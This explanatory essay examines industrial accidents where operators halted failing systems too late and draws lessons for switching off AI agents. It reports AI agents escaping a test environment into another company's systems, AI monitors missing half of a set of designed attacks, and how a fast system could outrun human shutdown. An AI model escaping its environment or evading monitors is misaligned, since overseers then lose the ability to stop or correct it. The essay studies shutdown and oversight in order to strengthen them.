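# Industrial accidents where operators failed to halt a failing system in time, and what they suggest about switching off a misbehaving AI

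## What it takes to halt a failing system in time

The operators of a reactor, a pipeline or a trading system usually have some way to stop it. But official inquiries into industrial accidents have repeatedly found that people who could have stopped a failing system did so too late or never did. These findings are relevant to the common claim that operators will switch off an AI if it misbehaves. President Trump put it casually when he said that we "always have something to stop them", as quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

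The claim mostly concerns AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing and executing code or moving money between accounts. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of Congress then introduced bills on AI "kill switches". Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, uses that term for any mechanism that shuts down or disables an AI system when it malfunctions or acts dangerously on its own, including one that only cuts off its internet access. The Senate blocked one of the bills, the AI Emergency Button Act, in September.

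Halting a system means ending its dangerous operation, whether or not anyone cuts the power. This broad definition suits AI because powerful systems run on many computers at once and, as Axios points out, there is no single plug to pull. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the House bill of that name would require large developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and also to block new requests to it, restrict its users, reduce its computing power or disable one of its capabilities.

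For the claim to hold, five conditions have to hold:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. They recognize that the trouble warrants a halt.
3. Someone is both able and willing to order the halt.
4. The stop mechanism works.
5. It works before the point of no return, the moment after which halting no longer prevents the serious harm.

Much of the public argument is about the fourth condition. Giella reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, dismissed the kill-switch debate because, he said, there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". He may well be right, but the other four conditions would still have to hold. Gates would rather have mandatory monitoring, which would help meet the first condition.

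### From the first sign to the stop

Operators usually first notice a failure through an alarm. The industry standard ISA-18.2, quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), defines an alarm as a signal "requiring a timely response", so a light that nobody needs to act on does not count. In 2005, at the Buncefield oil depot in England, a failed level sensor kept the high-level alarm from sounding as a tank filled. Akintoye and Harrow recount in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (2016) that an independent switch, which should have shut off the inflow, also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded. Operators can also face an alarm flood, in which more alarms sound in a short time than they can read and act on.

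Other AI models do much of the monitoring of AI agents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. According to company results reported by Axios, the monitors missed the same half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 of the 40 every time. Attacks designed for a test may not resemble what a misbehaving agent would do, so these figures don't measure how much the monitors miss in ordinary use. But they do show that the first condition is hard to meet.

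An operator who has noticed an alarm still has to work out what it means. An ambiguous alarm may fit both a harmless and a dangerous state of the system, and an operator who has met many false alarms has some reason to doubt the next one. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, conflicting cues, unfamiliar circumstances that call for consultation, and unclear priorities among competing goals can slow diagnosis and decision. Whole organizations can also gradually lose the ability to recognize trouble. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how a group comes to accept as normal a signal that it first judged to be a fault by its own standards.

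False alarms are also a reason to keep people involved in shutdown decisions. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a paper for process engineers, describes the ability to diagnose a false alarm, and so prevent a needless shutdown, as a strength of human operators. But checking takes time, and if the fault is real, it keeps growing while the operator checks.

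Workers need authority as well as nerve to order a halt. Some workplaces give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt an operation without a superior's permission. In others, a worried technician has to find a manager first. Much also depends on the burden of proof, which may be unstated: whether someone must show danger before stopping or show safety before continuing. If people must show danger before stopping, every doubt counts in favor of continuing. Under a default-to-stop rule, operation ends unless someone shows within a fixed time that the alarm is harmless. Axios reports that OpenAI now has a rule of this kind, which requires responders to pause an agent's activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

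Outside the companies, authority over an AI shutdown is less settled. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would involve and when it would be justified. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also questions who the "we" in its title would be.

Operators may have to work the stop mechanism by hand, or it may be a trip, an automatic shutdown that starts when a measurement reaches a set limit. (Engineers also call a reactor trip a scram.) A mechanism included in the design may be a disabled safety system, meaning a protective device that someone has bypassed, switched to manual or turned off. A mechanism that is intact can still fail if operators haven't practiced using it. In its guidance on fires in nuclear plants, the NRC tells plant staff not to rely on any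 manual action by operators until a crew has demonstrated it.

### The timing condition

A halt comes in time only if

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

with both sides counted from the same moment. The time to act includes however long the system takes to become safe after someone presses the button.

Process engineers work with nearly the same inequality. Akintoye and Harrow call the right-hand side the process safety time. They estimate it by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous level by the speed at which the measured quantity is changing. Their equation measures this time from the alarm setting, whereas the standard they cite measures it from the failure itself. If a fault grows for an hour before any alarm sounds, the operators have lost that hour, which only the standard's definition includes.

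One unit in their study, a distillation column in a chemical plant, had a high-pressure alarm at 0.9 bar and a design limit of 5.3 bar. If a blockage raised the pressure by, say, 0.11 bar a minute, it would take 40 minutes to climb the 4.4 bar from the alarm to the limit. If the crew took 5 minutes to notice the alarm, 15 to diagnose the blockage, 10 to decide and 5 to shut the column down, they would finish with 5 minutes to spare. If two gauges disagreed and the diagnosis took 25 minutes instead, they would finish 5 minutes too late. A 30-minute default-to-stop rule would not quite save them, because 5 minutes to notice the alarm, 30 to check and 5 to shut the column down would use all 40 minutes.

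The column in the study gave operators less time to respond than this invented one. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three failures of the unit, including a blocked outlet that drove up the pressure. The process safety times were well below the 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guideline recommends as the minimum for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. They concluded that an alarm could not be an effective layer of protection in those cases. In such cases, an automatic trip has to halt the process. *Can't we just unplug it?* makes the corresponding point that if an AI system becomes powerful or impactful fast enough, nobody can react in time to turn it off.

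Operators need spare time even when calculations show they can halt a system soon enough. A draft of the NRC's fire guidance calls for more time than a rehearsal takes, because rehearsals tend to leave out locked doors, stiff handwheels, smoke and colleagues getting in each other's way. Operators also need time to recover from a first mistake.

### Five conditions at 90 percent each

*Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper on alarms by the consultancy exida, gives 90 percent as a representative chance that an operator responds successfully. The figure assumes training, ample indications that a shutdown is necessary, constant monitoring and more than 20 minutes to act. ISA (2016), a professional society for automation engineers, cautions that human performance can be estimated but not calculated, so the 90 percent is best read as a planning convention.

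Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions holds 90 percent of the time. If they are independent, all five hold together in 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent of cases, so at least one fails about two times in five.

The NRC uses similar arithmetic in IDHEAS-ECA, its method for estimating the probability of human error. Analysts break an operator's task into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and count the task as failed if any one of these fails. They then compute the overall probability of error as

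1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

where Pc is the probability that people go wrong although they have enough time, and Pt is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available. Four independent failures at 10 percent each make a Pc of about 34 percent. With a Pt of 10 percent, the overall figure is 41 percent, the complement of the 59 above.

Independence is a poor assumption, though, because fatigue, thin training or a confusing display can make operators worse at noticing a problem, diagnosing it and deciding what to do, all on the same shift. Analysts using the NRC's method consider 20 such influences. A slow diagnosis also leaves less time for the steps after it. If we know only that each condition holds 90 percent of the time, the chance that all five hold can be anywhere from 50 percent (if the failures never coincide) to 90 percent (if they always do).

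So shared causes can raise the figure above 59 percent, because the failures cluster on the same days. But they also weaken backups. Two independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred, but if a single cause can disable both, the pair may be hardly better than one. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables of both safety equipment and its duplicates. According to the NRC, investigators found that the equipment was not independent because the cables were inadequately separated. A second operator who reads the same faulty gauge as the first is a similarly weak backup, and a second AI monitor built on the same model as the first may be too.

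### Four kinds of failure

"Failure to stop" can describe four different kinds of case. At Buncefield, nothing halted the filling before the tank overflowed. In other cases, the halt came too late to prevent the accident. Operators may also halt a machine but leave the hazard in place, because heat or pressure can remain inside it. And sometimes the mistake is starting a system that someone should have refused to start.

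Three famous accidents belong to different categories. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor had already shut down when operators cut back the cooling water that its hot core still needed, so the shutdown did not remove the hazard. At the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button late, and pressing it helped trigger the explosion that destroyed the reactor. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger that same year followed from a decision to start the flight.

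The same variety exists with AI agents. Stopping an agent does not remove the hazard if another program can still use the passwords it collected. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, halts an agent and blocks the credentials it needs, according to Axios. Releasing a new model, by contrast, is a decision to start a system.

### Judging after the fact

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more foreseeable than it was, once you know how it turned out. A reader who knows that the alarm was real sees a clear warning and several missed chances to act on it, but the operator saw one signal among many, and most of the earlier ones may have meant nothing. It is fairer to ask what the operator could have known at each minute, and what harm a halt would have done if the alarm had been false.

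Official investigators can often reconstruct from logs, recordings and wreckage what the instruments showed, who knew of it and when, and whether a working stop control was within reach. Sometimes they can also calculate the last moment when stopping the system would have prevented the accident. Their explanations of why somebody did not act are less reliable, because witnesses recall events already knowing the outcome. Their judgments about what another crew would have done are less reliable still.

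Inquiries also cannot show how often operators fail to act in time. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a conference paper from the process industries, states that the required actions went wrong or came too late in a disproportionate share of incidents. But inquiries begin with accidents, and they seldom cover shifts on which operators halted the system in time or rightly ignored a false alarm.

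## Ambiguous alarms: Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a nuclear reactor on Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water for more than two hours through a valve that its operators thought was closed. Alarms had been sounding since the first seconds, so the operators knew something was wrong. But most of the signs they saw fitted both a fairly harmless explanation and a dangerous one, and they settled on the harmless one.

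The reactor shut itself down almost at once, but it kept losing water. The operators could have stopped the loss by closing a single backup valve. Instead they turned down the emergency pumps that were replacing the water.

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, often called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. Besides testimony, the commission had data from a recorder that the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had installed temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed. Its account of what the plant did is therefore better supported than its account of what the operators were thinking.

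### How the reactor lost its water

The reactor heated water in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it liquid. This water flowed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply, called feedwater, into steam that drove the turbine. A tank attached to the loop, called the pressurizer, held water with a cushion of steam above it. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole loop contained.

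Shortly after 4:00 a.m., with the plant at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine shut down two seconds later. Since the steam generators were no longer getting water to boil, they carried away less heat, and the reactor's cooling water warmed and expanded. Pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, about 100 above normal, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to lower it. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor tripped, and its control rods dropped into the core and stopped the fission.

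Until then the plant had worked as designed. But a reactor still produces heat after a trip, because the radioactive material left by fission keeps decaying. This decay heat was only about 6 percent of what fission had been producing, but it was enough to destroy the core if nothing carried it away.

Thirteen seconds into the accident, pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open, and water and steam kept flowing out of the loop. After about two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started two large emergency core cooling pumps, which poured in about 1,000 gallons a minute. Roughly two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, one of the operators, switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He had seen the level in the pressurizer rising quickly and concluded that the loop was getting too full.

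The level then rose for another reason. About five and a half minutes into the accident, pressure was so low that water in the loop began to boil. Steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water out of it into the pressurizer, so the gauge showed a high level while the reactor was losing water. The operators took the high reading as further evidence of overfilling and began to drain water from the loop.

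In the first 100 minutes, the loop lost about 32,000 gallons through the stuck valve and the drain line, more than a third of its capacity. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, about a third of what the emergency pumps had been supplying. This comparison is rough, because the valve would have leaked faster at a higher pressure. But it is consistent with the Commission's finding that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not interfered with the pumps.

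### A light that showed the command

The control panel had a light for the relief valve. It went out when the control system cut the power that held the valve open, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close, so it would have gone out even if the valve had stayed open.

The plant had added the light because the same valve had stuck open about a year earlier, but the light could not show the operators that the valve was stuck open.

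Other signs were available, and each of them also had a second explanation:

| Sign | What the operators took it to mean | What was happening | What could have settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve light off | The valve had closed | The valve had stuck open after the command | A sensor on the valve itself |
| Pressurizer level rising | The loop was too full | Steam was pushing water out of the reactor | Pressure, which was low when an overfilled loop should have made it high |
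| Drain pipe hot | The pipe was still cooling after the valve's brief opening | Steam and water were still coming through | A temperature well above the usual one, over an hour or more |
| Coolant pumps shaking | The pumps might break | The pumps were moving steam along with water | Pressure and temperature read together, which implied boiling |

The best clue to the fault was the temperature of the drain pipe, which ran from the relief valve to a tank and would heat up if the valve was open. Under one emergency procedure, 200°F indicated an open valve, and another required operators to close the backup valve, known as the block valve, at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly, and the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, had seen readings of about 198°F in the plant's logs and could remember some just over 200°F. He recalled a reading of around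 230°F on the morning of the accident, and the recorded data reached 285°F. At the time, he thought the heat was left over from when the valve had opened normally.

His explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes. It became less so as the pipe stayed hot, but by then the operators had many other problems to think about. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators couldn't silence the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, the other operator at the controls, later testified that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Some of the useful indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point.

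Lit alarms were also common in that control room. One shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 lit. Operators had to learn to disregard most of them.

A second fault took up some of the operators' attention. Two valves that should have been open were closed, blocking the emergency supply of feedwater to the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered the panel light for one valve, and nobody knows why the operators missed the light for the other. Faust opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it added to the confusion while the operators were looking for their main problem.

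### Two hours and 22 minutes

At 4:11 an alarm signaled high water in the sump of the containment building, which surrounds the reactor. This sign was much less ambiguous, because the water had to be coming from a leak or a break. When Frederick learned how high the water was, he recommended turning off the sump pumps, because he didn't know where it came from and it might be radioactive. That was a sensible precaution, but nobody went on to work out that the water was coming from the reactor's own cooling loop.

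At 4:20 instruments counted more neutrons in the core than normal, another sign of steam where there should have been water. Temperature and pressure were rising in the containment building, so the operators turned on its fans and cooling equipment. Shortly after 5:00 the four large pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake violently. The operators followed their training and switched off two of them at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later to protect them from damage, which ended the forced flow of water.

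A more senior engineer, technical support superintendent George Kunder, reached the plant at about 4:45. He found the level off the top of its scale while pressure was low, a combination he had never seen. He realized the situation was very unusual, but he did not understand what it meant either.

Someone closed the block valve at 6:22, and the water stopped escaping. It is unclear whose idea this was. Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative at the plant, was on a conference call with Kunder and others shortly after 6:00. He testified that he asked whether the valve was shut. Kunder didn't know and sent someone to find out, and word soon came back that it was. Frederick, however, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and that he and his colleagues did so because they could think of nothing else to try.

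In two of these three accounts, the suggestion came from someone who had not spent the night believing that the valve was closed. This would make sense, because a newcomer has no earlier diagnosis to defend. But Kunder was a newcomer too, and he was in the plant for an hour and a half before anyone closed the valve. So a newcomer may help, but the accident is weak evidence that one will be enough.

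The valve was closed too late to prevent damage to the core. There were signs by about 6:00 that some fuel rods had burst, and by 6:15 the water was below the top of the core. The operators did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour, and then ran them hard for only 18 minutes. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been out of the water. The Commission estimated that anywhere from none of the fuel to a few tons of it had melted. When engineers could look inside the reactor years later, they found that about half the core had melted. Only about 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling loop.

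In terms of the timing condition, detection took seconds and closing the valve was quick once someone thought of it, but diagnosis took nearly all of the 2 hours and 22 minutes. It is hard to say when serious damage became unavoidable, because that depended on how much water the operators were adding as well as how much was escaping. But the first signs of burst fuel rods appeared about 20 minutes before anyone closed the valve, so the slow diagnosis was enough to make the halt too late.

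### The operators had learned to do this

Frederick's training led him to cut the emergency water, though the decision looks bizarre to anyone who knows that the reactor was losing water. Operators had learned never to let the loop "go solid", which meant filling it until no steam cushion remained in the pressurizer. Without the cushion, they would find pressure much harder to control and might damage the system. The rule is a good one in normal operation, when a high level in the pressurizer does mean that the loop contains a lot of water.

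The operators were poorly prepared to recognize that the reactor was losing coolant and that its water was boiling. Their training had never specifically covered the dangers of boiling in the core, even though Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, believed that boiling had occurred there during an incident a year earlier. The emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not mention that the reactor would keep losing coolant unless someone closed the block valve. The control panel displayed pressure and temperature, but did not directly indicate that the combination meant the water was turning to steam.

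The operators disabled a working safety system by throttling its pumps. They thought there was too much water in the reactor's cooling system, so reducing the flow seemed the cautious way to prevent damage. They also believed they were preventing damage when they switched off the shaking coolant pumps.

For this reason, a general instruction to stop when in doubt would not have helped much. The reactor had already stopped, and the operators might well have applied the instruction to the pumps. A more useful rule would have required anyone who wanted to turn off the emergency cooling to show that it was safe to do so. After the accident, the NRC adopted a similar rule, telling operators to leave the emergency pumps running until the water in the loop was safely below its boiling point.

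### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, had made the same mistake. A relief valve stuck open, and the level in the pressurizer rose while pressure fell. The operators interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they relied on the pressurizer level. They were luckier because the reactor was at only 9 percent power, so it had less heat to get rid of, and because someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

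Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigated. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote an internal memorandum urging the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions resulted. The Commission quotes him as warning that it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that such an event at full power would uncover the core.

Others raised the same problem. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to take the wrong action in an accident of this kind, but the NRC did not tell the utilities. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, analyzed the combination of rising water level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply, and never told its customers about his concern. It also had not told them that relief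 valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors.

Even if a warning had gone out, it might have been slow to reach the control room. Metropolitan Edison used technical analysts without nuclear backgrounds to screen reports from other plants. The reports could take months to reach the person in the training department who reviewed them, and he often left them for several more months. The department held one two-hour class each year on experience at other plants.

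People raised important safety issues, and sometimes studied them, but nobody resolved them or told those who most needed to know. The Commission described this as a lack of "closure". An operator at Three Mile Island had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility had done nothing.

Davis-Besse is also a useful check on hindsight bias. A different crew faced nearly the same combination of readings and made nearly the same error, which makes it less likely that the four men on duty on March 28 were unusually careless. But the Davis-Besse crew closed the block valve in 20 minutes, so it was possible to read the signs.

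### How much to blame the operators

The Commission reported that other investigations had blamed the accident on operator error. It agreed that operators' actions were the main factor in turning a minor incident into a serious accident, and that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had kept the emergency cooling on. But it didn't think this explained much. It blamed the utility, its suppliers and the NRC for poor training, confusing procedures, unheeded warnings and a badly designed control room. It concluded that these deficiencies made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable".

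At the congressional hearing recorded in the U.S. Congress's *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), Senator Gary Hart summed up the commission's findings as "the equipment is fine; it is just the people running it that are flawed". He found little comfort in this and asked whether nuclear plants had become too large and complex to operate safely.

Hart's summary doesn't describe the equipment's role quite fairly. The relief valve failed, the light misled the operators, and several instruments went off their scales because they weren't designed to measure accident conditions. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had also concentrated on large pipe breaks, which leave operators little time to act. The outcome of a small leak that develops over hours depends far more on what people can see and understand.

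A single accident isn't enough evidence to call such an accident "inevitable", but the Commission also had some numbers to support the word. A 1974 government study of reactor safety had estimated how often small leaks of this kind would occur. American plants had operated for a total of more than 400 reactor-years, long enough to expect such an accident by the study's estimates.

The drain pipe's temperature is another reason to look beyond the operators for causes of the accident. The utility's procedures called for closing the block valve when the pipe exceeded 130°F, and the pipe had been hotter than that for weeks. If managers had enforced the procedure, the block valve would have been closed before March 28, and a stuck relief valve could not have drained the reactor.

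### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which grew out of mid-twentieth-century radar work, describes the operators' problem more exactly. When there is danger, an alarm that sounds is a hit and one that stays silent is a miss. An alarm that sounds when there is no danger is a false alarm, and silence is then correct. The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases in which the alarm sounds, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it sounds.

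Most alarms go off when a measurement passes a threshold, such as the 130°F limit for the drain pipe. Lowering the threshold catches more real faults but also causes more false alarms, while raising it reduces both. Designers can improve one rate without worsening the other only by measuring something that better distinguishes a fault from normal operation. A sensor on the relief valve itself would have done this, but adjusting the existing light could not have.

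A good alarm can still be wrong most of the time when danger is rare. Suppose a process runs 100,000 times and is dangerous in 10 of them. The alarm has a hit rate of 99 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |
| All runs | 1,009.8 | 98,990.2 | 100,000 |

So only about 10 of 1,010 alarms, or 1 percent, are true. An operator who assumes every alarm is false will be right about 99 times out of 100 but will ignore every real danger. The same arithmetic applies to alerts about AI agents if the agents' dangerous behavior is as rare.

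The designer could raise the threshold. If this lowered the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent and the hit rate to 90 percent, there would be 9 true alarms among 109, or about one in 12. The operator would have much better reason to take each alarm seriously. But the alarm would miss one dangerous run in 10 instead of one in 100.

Whether to stop at an alarm depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let p be the chance that the alarm is true, H the harm that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

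p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

H / C > (1 − p) / p

In the example, the right-hand side is 999.9 / 9.9 = 101. If a needless stop costs $100,000, the operator should stop at every alarm as long as the accident would cost more than about $10.1 million. The cleanup at Three Mile Island, including replacement power and repairs, was estimated to cost at least $1 billion. It can therefore be right to stop even when the alarm is almost certainly false, though few people would find it easy to keep stopping after a hundred false alarms.

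A second sign can greatly change the odds. Before any alarm, the odds of danger in the example are 10 to 99,990, or 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 99 times as likely in a dangerous run as in a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds by 99, to 1 to 101. A second alarm of the same quality would bring them to 99 to 101, which is nearly even. A third would make danger about 99 percent likely. This works only if the alarms err independently, so that a harmless cause of one doesn't also set off the others.

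The valve light was equally likely to be off whether the valve was closed or stuck open, so it was no evidence of the valve's position. The operators treated it as close to proof that the valve was closed. The hot pipe, the low pressure, the water in the sump and the shaking pumps were each some evidence of a leak. Without an open valve or some other leak, all of these signs together would have required several separate coincidences. But the operators met them one at a time over an hour, amid many other alarms, and dealt with each as it came.

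The operators also underestimated the chance that a relief valve would stick open. Nine had already done so at plants like theirs. Babcock & Wilcox knew this but the operators did not, and somebody who knew it would have suspected the valve much sooner.

### Do people stop responding to false alarms?

James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). They gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true, depending on the group. About 90 percent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The rest responded to nearly all of the alarms or to almost none.

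Matching is a poor strategy if the students have no other way to tell which alarms are true. Suppose 75 percent are true and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Someone who responds to every alarm will be right 75 percent of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75 percent of them will be right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 percent of the time. Matching does even worse when a missed danger does far more harm than a needless response, as in a reactor.

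Students in a laboratory have little to lose from ignoring an alarm, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a trained operator would do it. Evidence from working air traffic controllers is more encouraging. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close, about 45 percent of which were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts failed to respond more often, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. The controllers had often begun to redirect the aircraft before the alert sounded.

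The difference probably arises because controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and judge an alert for themselves, whereas the students had only the alarm and its track record. The operators at Three Mile Island were in between, since they had other instruments but often had to check one ambiguous reading against another. If this explanation is right, giving operators an independent view of the hazard may help as much as reducing false alarms.

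### Milford Haven

In an alarm flood, even true alarms can stop being useful. On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, and lightning started a fire in one of its units. Operators shut down most of the affected plant but tried to keep running a large cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. An outlet valve on one of the unit's vessels had stuck closed, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel with no normal way out.

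Once the vessel was full, the liquid flowed through the pressure relief system into the pipework leading to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. This pipework could not handle so much liquid, and a corroded section broke. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded about five hours after the trouble began. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

Investigators from Britain's workplace safety regulator found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. A common benchmark in the process industries defines an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator, and each of these men faced about 125 in 10 minutes. Acknowledging them would have taken up most of their attention.

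According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, too many alarms made the operators' response less effective, and the control panel's graphics did not give them the overview of the process they needed. An overview could have shown that much more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, which would have exposed the stuck valve without anyone relying on the valve's own indicator.

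The flood of alarms was only part of the reason the operators did not shut the unit down in time. The Health and Safety Executive also criticized the attempts to keep it running when they should have shut it down. They had about five hours to do so, and most of that time had passed before the last 275 alarms. Recognizing that they no longer understood what the unit was doing would have been enough reason to shut it down, even without knowing which valve had stuck.

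## Explaining an alarm away and restarting: the Enbridge pipeline spill

On July 25, 2010, an oil pipeline called Line 6B burst in a wetland in Marshall, Michigan. Its operators, in a control room in Edmonton, Canada, received alarms within seconds and a leak alarm about five minutes later. They restarted the pumps twice and did not realize that the pipe had burst until an outsider phoned, more than 17 hours after it happened.

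About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil, and Enbridge, the pipeline's owner, estimated the cleanup cost at $767 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and estimated in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) that 81 percent of the oil entered the broken pipe during the two restarts, which lasted about an hour and a half in total. On that estimate, about 160,000 gallons would have escaped if the staff had left the pumps off.

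### A shutdown that hid the rupture

Line 6B ran 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Enbridge had planned a ten-hour stop starting that Sunday evening to fit its delivery schedule. At 5:55 p.m. an operator began switching off the pumps, one station after another, toward Marshall. At 5:58, in the last minute of this procedure, the pipe split open about 0.6 mile beyond the Marshall station, where corrosion and cracks had weakened it.

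Three alarms appeared almost at once, for an invalid pressure reading, low pressure at the station's intake and the automatic shutdown of the station. Two of them cleared within five seconds and then came back. The operator was already switching off the Marshall pump, so a stopped pump and unsteady pressure did not seem strange to him.

The leak alarm followed at 6:03. Enbridge's leak detection software compared the flow it calculated for each section of the line with the metered flow and raised an alarm if the difference was too large. Two minutes after the alarm, the analyst on duty, whose job was to interpret these alarms, told the operator that the cause was column separation, a gap of vapor in the oil. Such gaps form where the pressure is too low to keep the oil liquid, usually on high ground, and they make the software unreliable. The alarm soon cleared, and the operators stopped worrying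 about the low pressure. But these alarms clear after a shutdown whether or not there is a leak, because the oil stops flowing.

The analyst may well have been right that there was a gap in the oil. The software also shows the gap left by a large leak as column separation, so his diagnosis was compatible with a burst pipe. Nobody looked into why the gap had formed, and the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night.

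The shift changed at about 8 p.m. The new operator later said nobody had told him about the alarms. He knew that the Niles station, upstream of Marshall, would be out of service because an inspection tool was in the line, so he expected a difficult start and had an explanation for low pressure before he switched on a pump.

### Two restarts

The operator started the line at 4:04 a.m., and the first leak alarm came within eight minutes. A second analyst also attributed it to column separation. At 4:24 the pressure beyond Marshall was still less than 1 pound per square inch. A shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping to fill the gap, and another shift lead estimated that this would take about 20 minutes. The operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that the line had probably drained during the shutdown, "or else I'm leaking."

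At about 5:00 he reported that the estimated time had passed. He was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. The shift lead told him to shut the line down.

So far this was a reasonable way to treat an uncertain diagnosis, apart from the time it took. The staff had predicted how long a gap would take to fill, and they stopped when the prediction failed. But they then explained that failure away too. The NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012), a factual report that preceded the main one, describes a call at about 6:35 in which they went over the figures. They had pumped in about 1,600 cubic meters of oil. They thought that a little over 600 had drained out of the line during the shutdown and 270 had arrived at the far end, which left roughly 700 cubic meters, or 185,000 gallons, unaccounted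 for. The shift lead said the oil was either packed into the line somewhere or on the ground. The analyst thought they had not pumped hard enough, because with Niles out of service there was too little pressure to overcome friction and the rise in the ground.

The on-call supervisor saw two choices, "either consider it a leak, or try it again". The shift lead suggested consulting regional management first, but then checked the procedures. The analyst told him to call the alarm false, which would let the staff restart without management's permission. The supervisor approved another attempt.

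The second restart began at about 7:20 and lasted half an hour. More leak alarms sounded, and the pressure beyond Marshall never exceeded 4 pounds per square inch. The Sarnia terminal operator later said that he had warned the shift leads and the analyst of a possible leak, and that the analyst had dismissed the idea. An electrician phoned from Marshall and said he had walked around the station and found no oil. After shutting down again, the control room operator said that it looked like a leak to him and that "something about this feels wrong". When he went home after that, his colleagues were already looking for more pumping power.

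### The phone call

On the next shift, an operator looked back through the data and noticed Sunday evening's sudden loss of pressure. At 10:16 a shift lead phoned the regional manager in Chicago and asked whether someone should walk along the pipeline. The manager didn't think so. He said the weather was perfect and somebody would have noticed a rupture and smelled it, but "we haven't had any phone calls". He was willing to let the control room start the line a third time.

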